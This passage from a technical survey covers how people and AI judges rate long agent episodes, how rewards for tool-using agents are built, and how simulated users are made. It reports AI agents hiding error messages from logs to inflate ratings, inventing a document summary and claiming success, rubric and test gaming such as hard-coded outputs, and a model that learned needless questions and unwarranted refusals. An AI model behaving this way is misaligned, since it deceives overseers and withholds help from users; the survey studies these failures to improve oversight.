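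Practice may help annotators agree. In a calibration round on 100 other episodes, exact agreement was only 24.7%. The team then refined how annotators navigated the histories and recorded evidence, but kept the same definition of a root cause. Agreement improved, but the rounds used different episodes, so the improvement could have other causes.

None of these studies asked raters which of two episodes was better. The closest figure comes from InstructGPT, whose contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time when comparing single replies. Agreement on agent episodes probably depends on the pair. If one episode succeeded and the other failed, a rater who can recognise success will usually choose correctly. If both succeeded or both failed, the rater has to weigh partial progress, wasted steps and how serious the mistakes were, which is closer to the question on which people agree least.

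### What makes an episode hard to read

The visible result of an error often appears many steps after its cause. In *LongRCA Bench*, the median failed episode ran for another 48 steps after its root cause, and 28.4% ran for more than 100. Hu and colleagues labelled 619 failures by desktop agents and marked when each error first became evident. The median delay was 17 steps, and 60% of the errors that became evident did so only at the final step. By then, the rater has to remember or find an earlier detail that looked unimportant at the time.

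One 223-step episode in *LongRCA Bench* shows how several difficulties combine. A team of agents planned a three-day trip on a budget of $1,200. At step 73, the lodging agent began recording nightly prices as totals for two nights, so an apartment that cost $317 a night was listed at $317 for the whole stay. A verifying agent approved the budget and later approved the lodging again. During the final edit, the managing agent corrected a $100 error in the allowance for food and activities but left the lodging total unchanged.

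Flights cost $596 and two nights of lodging cost $634, so the trip already came to $1,230 before meals. The final itinerary left out the lodging price, so a rater who read only the itinerary would have no lodging figure to question. A rater who read the history would find several checks that had apparently passed. Raters also needed to know the benchmark's rule that prices were per night, because the original search result did not include it.

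In specialist work, such gaps in knowledge can hide whole classes of error. In *Beyond Final Answers*, Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026) studied 225 episodes in which teams of agents handled industrial maintenance tasks, such as finding faults in equipment and writing work orders. Of the failures they identified, 38.5% were procedural: an agent skipped, reordered or invented a required step, or falsely claimed to have completed one. A reader who does not know the prescribed workflow cannot tell that a step is missing.

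Raters may also be unable to see what the tools changed. In one episode from *CUA-Recovery*, the user asked for five events in a shared web calendar, but the agent created them in the computer's local calendar. The five events looked correct on screen, but nobody received an invitation. Screen recordings are a poor record of agents that work mainly through the command line. When an AI judge read terminal output and tool responses as well as screenshots, the measured success of OpenAI's GPT 5.5 on one test rose from 45.1% to 85.0%. The model was also allowed three attempts per task for the higher figure, so better evidence explains only part of the rise. Other effects, such as the results of following advice, have not yet happened when the rater reads the record.

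A bad decision can also lead to an acceptable result. One case in *LPS-BENCH* asks an agent to book theatre tickets with "the card we used last time", and the account contains three saved cards. An agent that picks one at random has a one-in-three chance of being right, and if it is, the booking looks the same as if it had asked first. A rater who judges only the outcome will approve both episodes, and training on those judgements will reinforce guessing. The criterion for this case instead requires the agent to notice the ambiguities before it tries to book.

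The agent's own report can make these problems worse, because it is the shortest and clearest part of the record. In another episode that Hu and colleagues describe, GPT 5.5 had to open a project document, summarise it and email the summary to a colleague for approval. It never opened the document, but it sent an email with a specific work plan, named collaborators and a deadline of June 26. The students attributed 9.1% of the 619 failures to invented data and another 10.8% to the agent stopping or reporting success too early.

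### When raters see only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Leon Lang, Davis Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed what happens when RLHF treats such judgements as though raters had seen everything. (This is a different Lang from the one behind the multi-turn preference algorithm in the previous section.) In their model, each episode has a true value to the person. The rater sees only some observations, forms a belief about what probably happened, and estimates the value from that belief. The rater's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to these estimates.

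Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true value of a policy's episodes and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ the average value that raters estimate. The two are related by

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + E^{+}(\pi) - E^{-}(\pi)$$

where $E^{+}$ is the average amount by which raters overrate episodes and $E^{-}$ is the average amount by which they underrate them. Ordinary RLHF, if it works perfectly, finds the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$. Suppose another policy has a higher true value. The trained policy then has a lower $J$ than the alternative and a $J_{\text{obs}}$ at least as high, so its $E^{+} - E^{-}$ must be larger. Compared with the better policy, raters must overrate it more, underrate it less, or both.

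The paper calls the first pattern deceptive inflation. In its example, an agent installs software and redirects error messages so that they never reach the log the person reads. In a version with invented numbers, an honest agent installs the software correctly 70% of the time, and its failures leave an error in the log. A second agent succeeds only 60% of the time but suppresses every error. Raters value a success at 1 and a failure at 0, and they believe a clean log means a 90% chance of success. The honest agent earns an average rating of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The second agent always shows a clean log and earns 0.9, so training selects the worse agent.

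The paper calls the other pattern overjustification, in which a policy gives up real value to reassure the rater. For example, an agent might print a long log of every successful command when the user wanted a short answer. This is honest, but it makes the agent worse to use.

Raters' judgments therefore depend on what they believe about the agent. A rater who knew that the second agent always hid its errors would value its clean log at only 0.6, less than the honest agent's 0.63. In practice, raters rarely know how the current policy behaves, and its behavior changes during training. A developer could instead model what raters can see and what they infer from it. Lang, Foote and colleagues show that this can recover the true values in some cases but not in others. If two kinds of episode always leave raters with the same belief, the raters' preferences can only be used to estimate an average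 value for the two. Raters need access to the missing evidence to tell them apart, because more comparisons of the same records will not help.

### Work that persuades but is wrong

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how the incentive described by the theory affects people. They used two tasks with known correct answers: questions about long reading passages from the QuALITY dataset, and programming problems from the APPS dataset. People had roughly three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. Wen and colleagues compared these decisions for a model before and after RLHF.

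After RLHF, people judged more of the models' answers correct, although the models had not become better at the tasks. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people accepted as right, rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18.3 on the programming problems. Among other things, the trained models invented evidence or quoted selectively from the passages, and wrote programs that passed the raters' own tests but failed on other inputs.

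The result, which drew wide attention as evidence that RLHF makes models more misleading, now looks much weaker. In *Is the Evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" Valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) reviewed the code and reported serious bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. They corrected one experiment and found no support for the original claim. They questioned whether these experiments show the effect of the incentive to mislead in ordinary RLHF, but did not dispute that the incentive exists.

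The experiments also used small models and single answers, so they would be weak evidence about current agents even without the bugs. The invented project summary in *CUA-Recovery* shows that a more recent agent can give a false account of its work, but nobody has traced that behaviour to human approval during training. A developer can look for the problem by keeping some tasks with an automatic check that neither the raters nor the reward uses. If approval rises during training but success on those tasks does not, raters are probably rewarding how the work looks.

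### The cost of reading

Reading an episode carefully takes a long time. For *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) employed three professional data scientists, each with more than ten years of experience. They spent about 20 minutes on each episode from τ-bench, a test with simulated customer-service conversations, and about 30 minutes on each data-science coding episode. Annotators for *LongRCA Bench* typically took 30 to 40 minutes per annotation. *Counsel* also cites earlier work in which annotators needed about two hours per software-engineering episode.

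At 20 minutes per episode, comparing two episodes takes 40 minutes, so 10,000 comparisons with one rater each take about 6,700 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work for one person. Three raters per pair would take 20,000 hours. At the software-engineering rate, even one rater per pair would take 40,000 hours. By contrast, people needed about four seconds per comparison to judge the video clips used to train a simulated robot to do backflips.

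The 6,700 hours are only an indication. The annotators for *Counsel* read episodes in which an AI judge had flagged at least one error and decided whether each flag was correct, rather than choosing between episodes. Finding errors without such flags would probably take longer. Simply choosing the better of two episodes might take less time, because the rater can stop once one episode has clearly failed, and reading the second attempt at a task is quicker than reading the first.

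Ranking several attempts at the same task would reduce the reading time per comparison. Four episodes take 80 minutes to read and yield six pairs, or about 13 minutes per pair, so 10,000 pairs would take about 2,200 hours. But the six pairs come from only four readings, so they contain less information than six independent comparisons, and misreading one episode affects three of them. The rater also has to keep four long episodes in mind.

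### Aids for raters, and what they may bias

None of the agent studies described here had people judge the same episodes with and without a particular aid, so the evidence about aids is mostly indirect.

Rubrics have the best record, with the highest agreement in the table coming from Chen and colleagues, whose annotators had a specific criterion for every case. This may be partly because the annotators did not have to decide the hardest question themselves. In the study's ambiguous cases, an agent fails if it guesses instead of asking. Two raters will apply that rule the same way even if the user would have preferred a sensible guess. A rubric also draws raters' attention away from anything its writers did not think of. A developer can measure how much a rubric changes judgements by collecting some overall preferences before showing it to raters, then counting how many they reverse after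 seeing it.

Factual activity summaries help annotators navigate long episodes. For *LongRCA Bench*, a DeepSeek model described what happened in each part of an episode and was told not to judge the cause of failure. Annotators still had to support every label with the original record, which was a sensible precaution. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the summaries saved time or improved accuracy. If a summary omits an important event, every rater who relies on it may miss that event, and their shared mistake will look like agreement.

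Reviewing an episode in segments gives raters less to remember but can separate an error from the instruction that caused it. The evidence here comes from language models, not people. On all 1,140 failed episodes in *LongRCA Bench*, a model found the exact root cause 7.6% of the time when it read the whole record at once, 5.3% when it scanned the record step by step, and 3.4% when it repeatedly halved the record. A method that combined segment summaries with an outline, the original text of suspicious steps and earlier instructions reached 24.1%. People may not respond the same way, but the results suggest that a rater who reads one segment also needs an outline of the episode and the instructions that led to that segment.

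Reviewing an episode in segments may also penalise sensible exploration. In a coding episode from *Counsel*, an AI judge that saw only the steps so far flagged a reasonable intermediate step as an error. A human annotator who saw the complete record rejected the flag.

Replay tools let a rater check the state of the system instead of relying on the agent's account. Hu and colleagues could replay recorded actions on a desktop and confirm that the resulting state contained the error. This required a controlled environment in which the same actions always had the same effect, with automatic updates and notifications switched off. Such control isn't possible with live websites and real users. Replay can also make raters too harsh, since they may blame an agent for missing something that only became visible later, so they need to know what information the agent had at each step.

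None of these studies compared experts with other people on the same episodes, so they cannot show how much expertise helps raters catch specialist errors. Experts in a small group can also agree because they share assumptions. The two annotators in *LPS-BENCH*, for example, worked on the same project and may have had the same ideas about what counts as unsafe. Experts may value good technique more than users do, which a developer can test by having some intended users compare the same episodes.

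AI-written critiques let annotators check specific proposed errors instead of searching an episode for errors themselves. The three annotators for *Counsel* labelled each flagged error as correct, correctly located but poorly explained, or not an error. On 15 episodes that all three labelled, their Krippendorff's α, another chance-corrected measure on which 1 means perfect agreement, was about 0.78. People may therefore agree more when they check a proposed error than when they have to find one, although the tasks and annotators differed from those in *LongRCA Bench*. All three also read the same critique, which could have made their labels more alike.

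In controlled work on shorter texts, Saunders and colleagues (2022) found in *Self-critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* that people noticed more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques. In long agent episodes, the critiques themselves need checking. Annotators for *Counsel* accepted the location of about 88% of the errors that the strongest AI judge flagged, but both the location and the explanation for only about 65%. In the industrial episodes, an AI judge found an unsupported claim or action in 79.1% of cases and human reviewers in 68.3%. Badave and colleagues report agreement between the judge and the humans at κ = 0.456.

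*Counsel* also leaves out errors that the judge missed, because annotators reviewed only what the judge had flagged. Preferences collected this way could favour agents whose mistakes the judge misses. To estimate how many errors the judge misses, a developer can have people review a random sample of episodes without showing them any critique, including episodes in which the judge flagged nothing.

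## Building a reward for tool-using agents from human judgement

Reflection, an AI company, generated more than 100 million attempts while training its model Beam, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). At 20 minutes per attempt, one person would need about 18,500 years of full-time work to read them all, so a scorer built from a much smaller set of human judgements has to grade almost all of them. Reflection collected new labels on 200 to 300 prompts every two weeks for the reward that depended most directly on people.

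An early agent of this kind answered questions by browsing the web. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-based browser and first trained it to imitate people doing the same task. Raters then compared finished answers to the same question, each with the references the model had collected while browsing, so they could check a claim without repeating the search.

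WebGPT trained a reward model to predict the raters' choices. Its best version used rejection sampling: it wrote several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. This version did not use the scores to update the policy. On questions from Reddit users, people preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

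This reward covered the final answer and the evidence the agent had selected, but not the search itself. An agent can make a wrong claim look well supported by quoting selectively, and an answer scores the same whether the agent found its source at once or after twenty wasted searches. Leaving the search unscored matters little for browsing, which changes nothing in the outside world, but leaving steps unscored matters more for an agent that edits files or bookings, because its final answer can omit what it did along the way.

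### A reward model for tool calls

*One Model to Critique Them All* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ToolRM, a family of reward models that judge an agent's individual steps without seeing how the episode ends. Each model reads the conversation so far and two candidates for the agent's next message, writes an evaluation of both and picks the better one.

Its training labels come from a program, not from people. Li and colleagues took recorded tool-use conversations from seven public datasets, cut them after each message by the assistant, and treated that message as the reference. Five language models then wrote alternatives, which the program scored by comparing their tool calls with those in the reference:

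$$\hat{s} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{\hat{c}}\;\mathbb{1}[\text{same tool}]\cdot\frac{\text{arguments with identical values}}{\text{distinct arguments in either call}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of calls in the reference, and $\hat{c}$ ranges over the candidate's calls. Suppose the reference books a flight for Friday with an aisle seat and one bag. A candidate that books Friday with a window seat and one bag scores 2/3. Any candidate that makes more or fewer calls than the reference scores 0. An agent that checked the fare first would score 0 if the reference booked straight away, even if most customers would want the check.

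The team dropped cases in which every candidate was perfect or none was. They selected 30,000 pairs from the rest, favouring complex calls and balancing the data sources and the size of the score gaps. They trained ToolRM with GRPO, giving it a reward of 1 when it picked the higher-scoring candidate. An earlier model, trained to predict the scores directly, imitated the distribution of scores in the training data and did poorly on unfamiliar tasks.

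On a test of 2,983 comparisons, ToolRM's verdict counted only if it was the same in both presentation orders. The best version, with 4 billion parameters, reached 71.9%, up from 57.6% before training. Claude 4 Sonnet, a much larger general model, reached 64.2%. On multi-turn tasks, however, ToolRM reached only 52.1%, while random guesses kept the same across both orders would get 50%. InternLM2-7B-Reward, which outputs a single score and was trained on 2.4 million preference pairs, reached 61.2% on those tasks.

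ToolRM also raised accuracy on 823 other tasks by up to 3.2 percentage points when it was used to choose among several candidate calls. When a model revised its calls using ToolRM's critiques, accuracy rose by 11.4 points, though critiques from the untrained version gave most of that gain. These experiments did not train an agent on ToolRM's judgements. Doing so would be a harder test, because training amplifies whatever a reward model overrates. A developer with human comparisons of tool calls could use them in place of the matching program and keep the rest of the method.

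### AI judges with a rubric

A developer can also prompt a language model to judge the whole episode. Wang and colleagues tested six judging methods, each with five language models, on their human-labelled phone episodes. The judges agreed with the human labels on 76% to 91% of episodes. The simplest method, which showed the model the list of actions and 48 screenshots spread over the episode, reached 90.9% with the best model. A method that showed only the final screen and its underlying text reached at most 83.8%. More images did not always help. At about the same cost, one judge scored 91.2% with 16 fairly sharp screenshots and 86.6% with 192 blurred ones.

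Different models made opposite mistakes as judges. GPT-5-mini mostly erred by rejecting successful episodes, often because it relied on the last screen and missed that the agent had finished the task earlier. Qwen2.5-VL-72B mostly erred by accepting failed ones, for example when the agent had found a car park but not the nearest one.

Accepting failures is especially damaging when the agent is still weak. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of its episodes, and a judge correctly classifies 90% of successes and 90% of failures. The judge correctly approves 9% of all episodes and wrongly approves another 9%, so half of the episodes it rewards are failures.

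To see what such errors do in training, Wang and colleagues trained the same phone agent with four sources of reward:

| Source of reward | Agreement with human labels | Best success rate, easy tasks | Best success rate, all 116 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 as judge | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen as judge | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

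The automatic check had an advantage because the team also used it to measure the trained agents. The bottom two rows are a fairer comparison. The two judges were equally accurate, but 93.7% of the episodes that GPT-5.2 approved were real successes, compared with 80.2% for Qwen. The agent trained with GPT-5.2 did slightly better at its peak, but the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that wrong approvals do more harm than wrong rejections.

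For professional documents such as reports and spreadsheets, Reflection wrote a rubric for each task, with criteria weighted by their practical consequences. A judge with its own tools opened the files, checked the calculations and sources, and scored each criterion. The episode's reward was 1 if the total score passed a threshold and 0 otherwise.

A rubric can reward work that meets its criteria without serving their purpose. To find these flaws, Reflection gave some models the rubric and had them try to score well without doing the job. It also had a second judge assess whether the same document achieved the professional goal, and took disagreement between the judges as a sign of a weak rubric. During training, an integrity judge checked for shortcuts such as claims without a real source, and any episode in which it found one received no reward.

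In general tool-use tasks, the scorer could also use information the agent lacked. For example, an episode might have to end with a particular database state, while the simulated user disclosed the necessary details only when asked. Reflection checked that this user never gave away the expected answer. An agent earned 1 only if it met every criterion, with no partial credit.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a related single-reply environment with about 22 criteria per task, where requiring a reply to meet every criterion produced more complete successes than averaging the criteria did. But this strict rule compounds the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly fails a satisfied criterion 2% of the time, independently for each criterion, a perfect reply passes all 22 only 64% of the time ($0.98^{22} \approx 0.64$).

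### Adding and multiplying scores

When a program can check only part of an episode, developers have to combine its result with a judged score. Suppose an airline customer asks for a flight on Friday. Let $c$ be 1 if the database shows the new booking and 0 otherwise, and let $q$ be the judged score for quality, between 0 and 1. The table compares two sums with a product for three invented episodes.

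| Episode | $c$ | $q$ | $c+q$ | $c+2q$ | $c \times q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight moved, curt message | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Flight not moved, warm and well-organised message | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Flight moved, warm and well-organised message | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 0.9 |

With equal weights, the curt success scores higher than the well-presented failure. If quality counts double, the failure scores higher, 1.8 to 1.4. With a reward of $c + wq$, a better-presented failure outscores a success whenever $w$ times the difference in quality exceeds 1. If the reward is the product $cq$ instead, a failed episode can never outscore a successful one.

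Adding a quality score to the success reward is still unsafe with GRPO when the quality weight $w$ is small, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If every attempt in a group fails, only $wq$ differs between them, and the division cancels $w$. The best-presented failure then gets the same positive advantage whether $w$ is 2 or 0.01, and the policy learns to write better confirmations of bookings it did not make. If quality is multiplied by success instead, all these attempts score 0 and the policy learns nothing from them.

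Multiplication also has drawbacks. The curt success earns only 0.2, barely more than a failure, although the customer got the flight. Using $c(1+q)$ would give the three episodes 1.2, 0 and 1.9, so even the curt success would earn much more than a failure. Both formulas give zero to every episode that fails the automatic check, so they can't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt, and an episode that the check wrongly fails earns nothing however high its judged quality.

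*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), a report on the Agents-A1 model from Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, uses judged quality only to rank failures. In *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), the advantage of episode $i$ is

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{out}} + 0.5\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{failed}]\cdot A_i^{\text{proc}}$$

where $A^{\text{out}}$ compares success or failure across all attempts at a task, and $A^{\text{proc}}$ compares the share of rubric items satisfied among the failed attempts. This lets an agent learn from near misses on hard tasks. It can also reinforce them. If one attempt in eight succeeds and one failure satisfies more of the rubric than six equally poor failures, that failure gets an advantage of about +0.8, while the success gets about +2.6.

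Few papers directly compare adding reward scores with multiplying them. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a program's verdict on code with a model's estimate of how closely the solution resembles human work. In one task, cheating the program was easy to learn but easy for the model to detect. Adding the two scores still rewarded the cheating, while multiplying them reduced its reward to zero. In a bug-fixing task, the two methods did about equally well. *VeriGate* (2026) studied scores for individual reasoning steps and found that using the program's verdict as a gate, which kept the two signals separate, worked better than adding the verdict to every step at a fixed weight.

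Reflection also used gates for Beam. When a coding attempt passed its tests, a judge looked for signs of cheating, such as hard-coded outputs, and could cancel the credit for correctness. The judge saw only the final code change. In another environment, a reply had to pass both a program that checked for the requested format and a judge that decided whether the reply addressed the request. Reflection had found that with the program alone, the model learned to avoid the underlying task.

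### Two separately trained teachers

Reflection trained two versions of Beam, an agentic expert and an alignment teacher. It trained the agentic expert on mathematics, coding, terminal use, web search and professional documents, using tasks graded by a program or rubric. It trained the alignment teacher for safety, accuracy, instruction following and helpfulness, and also on the general tool-use tasks, 59% of which involved a simulated user. Those conversations averaged about 13 turns and 30 tool calls.

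Helpfulness in open conversation had no automatic check, so its reward came from human preferences. Annotators compared Beam's replies with replies from other models and rated them on nine attributes, including correctness, coverage, focus and tone. Five people labelled each pair, and the final label was the mean of the three labels that agreed most. Leaving out the other two makes the final label more stable but hides real differences in taste.

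Reflection used these labels to calibrate a generative reward model, a language model that writes a judgement. The reward model compared the policy's final answer with an anchor, a fixed reply from another model, and chose one of five levels from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured, corresponding to rewards from 0 to 1. Comparing replies again worked better than scoring each one separately, which put all the attempts at a prompt within about a quarter of the reward range. The reward model gave higher rewards to longer replies, so Reflection subtracted a penalty for length.

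Each training conversation ended after the policy's reply to the user's first message, so the preference reward had the usual limits of turn-level feedback.

### How Beam learned to ask needless questions

In some of the simulated-user tasks, the user left out details at the start, so the agent had to ask follow-up questions. After training on these tasks, the alignment teacher also began asking unnecessary follow-up and clarifying questions in other conversations, probably because asking earned reward in the tool tasks and the habit spread to requests that already contained enough information.

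The *Beam Model Technical Report* does not compare this run with one without the simulated-user tasks. It also lists follow-up questions among common ways of gaming the preference reward. The tool tasks may have introduced the habit of asking follow-up questions, and the preference reward may then have failed to discourage it or even encouraged it.

Reflection added two AI graders to the preference reward. One penalised unnecessary content, such as follow-up questions and passages in which the model validated its own work. The other penalised withheld content, such as a clarifying question in place of an answer or an unwarranted refusal. Reflection weighted each flag according to its precision, the share of flagged replies that people also considered faulty. It multiplied the preference reward by the two graders' factors.

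The report does not give the exact formula, but a simple version would be

$$R = r_{\text{pref}}\,(1 - w_1 f_1)(1 - w_2 f_2)$$

where $r_{\text{pref}}$ is the preference reward, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are 1 when a grader flags the reply and 0 otherwise, and the weights reflect each flag's precision. Suppose a reply with a needless question at the end has a preference reward of 0.75, and the flag has a weight of 0.6. Its final reward is 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30. A slightly less polished reply without the question keeps its full 0.65, so training now favours leaving the question out. A flag that is often wrong would get a smaller weight and do less damage to good replies.

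According to Reflection, the penalties reduced both follow-up questions and clarifications. The report gives no figures for the weights, the measured precision or the size of the reduction. It is also unclear whether Beam now asks fewer useful questions. With the preference reward, asking which Newport the user means can never help the model, because the user never answers. A developer could test for this by measuring how often the model asks questions on two sets of requests, one that requires them and one that doesn't.

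Such a flag also becomes less precise as the penalty makes needless questions rarer. Suppose a grader catches 80% of needless questions and wrongly flags 5% of other replies. If 40% of replies contain a needless question, 91% of its flags are correct. Once training has cut that share to 5%, only 46% are correct, and a penalty kept at its old weight would punish more good replies than bad ones.

### Merging the two teachers

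To combine the agentic expert and the alignment teacher, Reflection trained a third model, the student, by on-policy distillation. The student writes its own replies and trajectories. For each one, a teacher computes next-token probabilities at every point in the text, and training reduces the KL divergence between the student's probabilities and the teacher's. Because the method is on-policy, the student is trained on situations its own choices have led to, which recorded examples from the teachers might not cover.

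Reflection used no separate reward in this stage. The agentic expert supervised all coding and mathematics tasks, and the alignment teacher supervised all ordinary conversation and safety tasks. For tool-use tasks that needed both skills, the agentic expert supervised 60% of attempts on average and the alignment teacher 40%. Reflection therefore did not have to put unit-test results and human preferences on a common scale, though it still had to decide how often each teacher should supervise.

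The student roughly matched its teachers. It scored 40.2 on DeepSWE, a coding test, compared with 43.4 for the agentic expert. On a banking test of tool use, it scored 35.1, compared with 26.0 for the alignment teacher. But distillation copies a teacher's faults too, and the student had no reward that could correct them. If the alignment teacher still asked needless questions in ordinary conversation, the student would learn to ask them.

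Reflection also tested whether the student behaved like one teacher or the other depending on how a prompt looked. When it placed difficult reasoning problems inside casual conversation, performance did not fall much. But models sometimes ignored small changes to these prompts, such as a request for a different output format.

### Checking the reward during training

Developers need human labels that played no part in building the reward. When Reflection compared Beam with GLM 5.2, another open model, its AI judge predicted that people would prefer Beam 56.5% of the time, and human raters preferred it 56.3% of the time. The close match is encouraging, but such measurements are imprecise. With one verdict on each of 250 prompts, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about six percentage points. Developers can use a batch of that size to detect that the policy has learned to exploit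 the reward, but not to detect a slight decline in quality.

The labels also need replacing as the policy changes. In early batches, coverage influenced people's overall preferences most. As Beam's replies improved, coverage mattered less and focus mattered more. A reward fitted only to the early labels would have kept pushing for longer, more complete answers after people had started to prefer more focused ones. In Reflection's first version of this training, scores peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. With stronger judges, stronger anchors and fixes for known exploits, the final version improved throughout training.

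Some unwanted habits can be predicted before training starts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses an equation from population genetics:

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2k\,g\,p\,(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the share of replies that show a behaviour and $L$ is its log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. The constant $k$ depends on the training recipe. The term $g$ is the difference in reward between replies with and without the behaviour, measured in standard deviations among attempts at the same prompt. If $g$ is positive, training makes the behaviour more common. Reflection estimated $g$ from a few dozen scored groups of replies and used the predictions to change rewards that would have encouraged template-heavy answers and unnecessary formatting. A developer could check whether a reward encourages needless questions in the same way, but the method only covers behaviours that someone has thought to measure.

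To find other scoring errors, people should read the highest-scoring episodes, where a reward model's overestimates are concentrated. If a scorer occasionally gives a failed episode an excellent score, a random sample may miss the problem, while the top fifty may be almost all failures of this kind. People should also read a random sample, because good episodes that the scorer rated too low won't be in the top fifty. To judge each episode, they need the full trajectory and the final state of the system.

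## Building a simulated user

Logs of old conversations do not contain users' answers to questions that only a new policy would ask, and real users will not repeat a conversation for every attempt in a GRPO group. A user simulator can reply to any message as often as needed, but its replies may differ from what a person would write.

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "counterfactual" for a prediction of how a given situation would change if the agent took a given action.

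Training needs many of these replies. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with eight conversations for each of 64 tasks per update. That is about 51,000 conversations over 100 updates, each up to 16 turns long.

### What the simulator writes, and what it knows

At each turn the simulator draws the user's next message from a distribution

$$x_{t+1} \sim u(\,\cdot \mid c, H_t, y_t)$$

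where $H_t$ is the conversation so far and $y_t$ is the policy's latest message. The context $c$ holds what the simulator knows and the policy has to find out, such as the user's goal, the booking number and sometimes a persona.

The simulated user's messages have to reveal its goal at a believable pace, because people rarely state everything they want at the start. The simulator also has to determine when to end the conversation, and real users mostly leave without telling the assistant how it did. Some simulators also write a private thought or a rating, which developers can use in training but the policy cannot see during the conversation.

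The amount of detail in $c$ is a trade-off. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that they could not steer a simulator towards a task without giving it a goal, but that when they gave it a complete specification, it repeated the text. They settled on a one-line summary of what the user wants. However, a summary has too little detail for tasks with an automatic check. For example, an agent cannot rebook a ticket if the simulated customer does not know the booking number.

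### Prompting an assistant to play the user

The cheapest simulated user to build is a role-playing simulator. A developer tells a general assistant model that it is a customer, gives it a goal, such as moving a flight to Friday and landing before three, and lets it write. The model's training as an assistant makes this role harder to play.

A role-playing simulator might open with "Hello, I'd like to move booking KX41 to Friday, arriving before 3 p.m., please." The agent searches once and offers a flight, and the simulator thanks it and confirms. A real customer might write "need to change my flight". When the agent asks for the booking number and the day, they answer only "friday". When it offers a flight that lands at five, they write "no too late", though they hadn't mentioned a time. Two messages later they say Thursday would be fine if it's cheaper. Only the second customer gives the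 policy practice at repeating a question, working out an unstated limit or noticing that the goal has changed.

Naous, Laban and colleagues measured several ways in which a model playing the user still behaves like an assistant. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it was unsure and asked the user for the answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer its own question 61% of the time, compared with 20% for the smaller GPT-4o mini, so a stronger assistant can be a worse simulator. GPT-4o also almost never ended a conversation where the real user had. The team had already tuned the prompts, with instructions to spread information over several turns, keep messages short and make occasional typos. A detector of AI-written text still rated GPT-4o's messages as 3% likely to be human on average, compared with 90% for real users'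 messages.

Cooperative simulated users make tasks easier for the agent. Phan and colleagues tested one fixed agent with different users on τ-bench, a customer-service test. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people and in 82.4% to 84.4% of conversations with three leading assistant models playing the user. Two small open models instead lowered the success rate by about 15 points, so prompting a model to play the user does not always make the task easier. With simulators trained to play users, the agent's success rate came within 10.3 points of its rate with real people.

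### Real openings and personas

One partial remedy is to copy the first user message from a log and have the simulator write the rest. The policy then receives real requests in users' own words, including some too vague to answer. This needs no extra training and works with any simulator, but the later user messages are still synthetic.

Developers use personas to make simulated users more varied. A persona can be a single line saying that the user is, for example, private, impatient or new to the subject. Models tend to overact such lines. Phan and colleagues cite earlier work, *RealUserSim*, in which hand-written instructions produced exaggerated behaviour that varied with the underlying model. In their own retail example, simulators both underplayed and overplayed a private person who shares information only when necessary. The recorded human asked why the shop needed a name and ZIP code,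 then gave both. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave them as soon as the agent asked. The larger MIMESIS simulator kept refusing and finally asked for a transfer, so the shop never changed the order.

A persona built from behaviour is easier to check than one built from adjectives. *To Align Long, Plan Short* (Radmehr, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) models students in two educational simulations, a physics game and a pharmacy. It groups the physics students using six published behaviour profiles and derives five pharmacy profiles by clustering real records. Each profile lists "hard" signatures, which every student in the group showed, and "soft" ones, which at least two thirds showed. A reader can then check a generated record for these signatures.

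Sessions in the physics game can last up to 185 actions, and a model drifts from its profile over a session that long. Two components therefore share the work. A planner reads the profile and sets targets for the next segment, such as how many tests the student will run. A second component then chooses individual actions to fit that plan without seeing the profile. The generated records matched their profiles better than records from a model that chose each action without a plan.

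### Fine-tuning on what users wrote

A fine-tuned simulator learns from the user's messages in chat logs, which assistant training normally ignores. UserLM, which Naous, Laban and colleagues built at Microsoft Research, is the standard example. They started with WildChat, a public collection of conversations between ChatGPT and its users, removed near-duplicates, and used GPT-4o to summarise each user's goal in general terms. Each conversation with $K$ user messages became $K+1$ training examples, one for each message and one in which the correct output was a special token that ends the conversation. They split the data by user, so nobody in the test set had contributed to training.

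The team trained its user simulators on about 344,000 conversations. It started from base models, which had learned only to continue text, because simulators that started from assistant models were worse at predicting users' messages. The simulator built on an 8-billion-parameter assistant did worse than the one built on a 1-billion-parameter assistant.

The larger UserLM stayed in the user role in 94% of the tests in which GPT-4o had often answered its own question. It also predicted the end of a conversation better, with an F1 score of 63.5 versus 1.4 for GPT-4o. When the assistant suggested a different topic, UserLM kept to its original request 95% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o.

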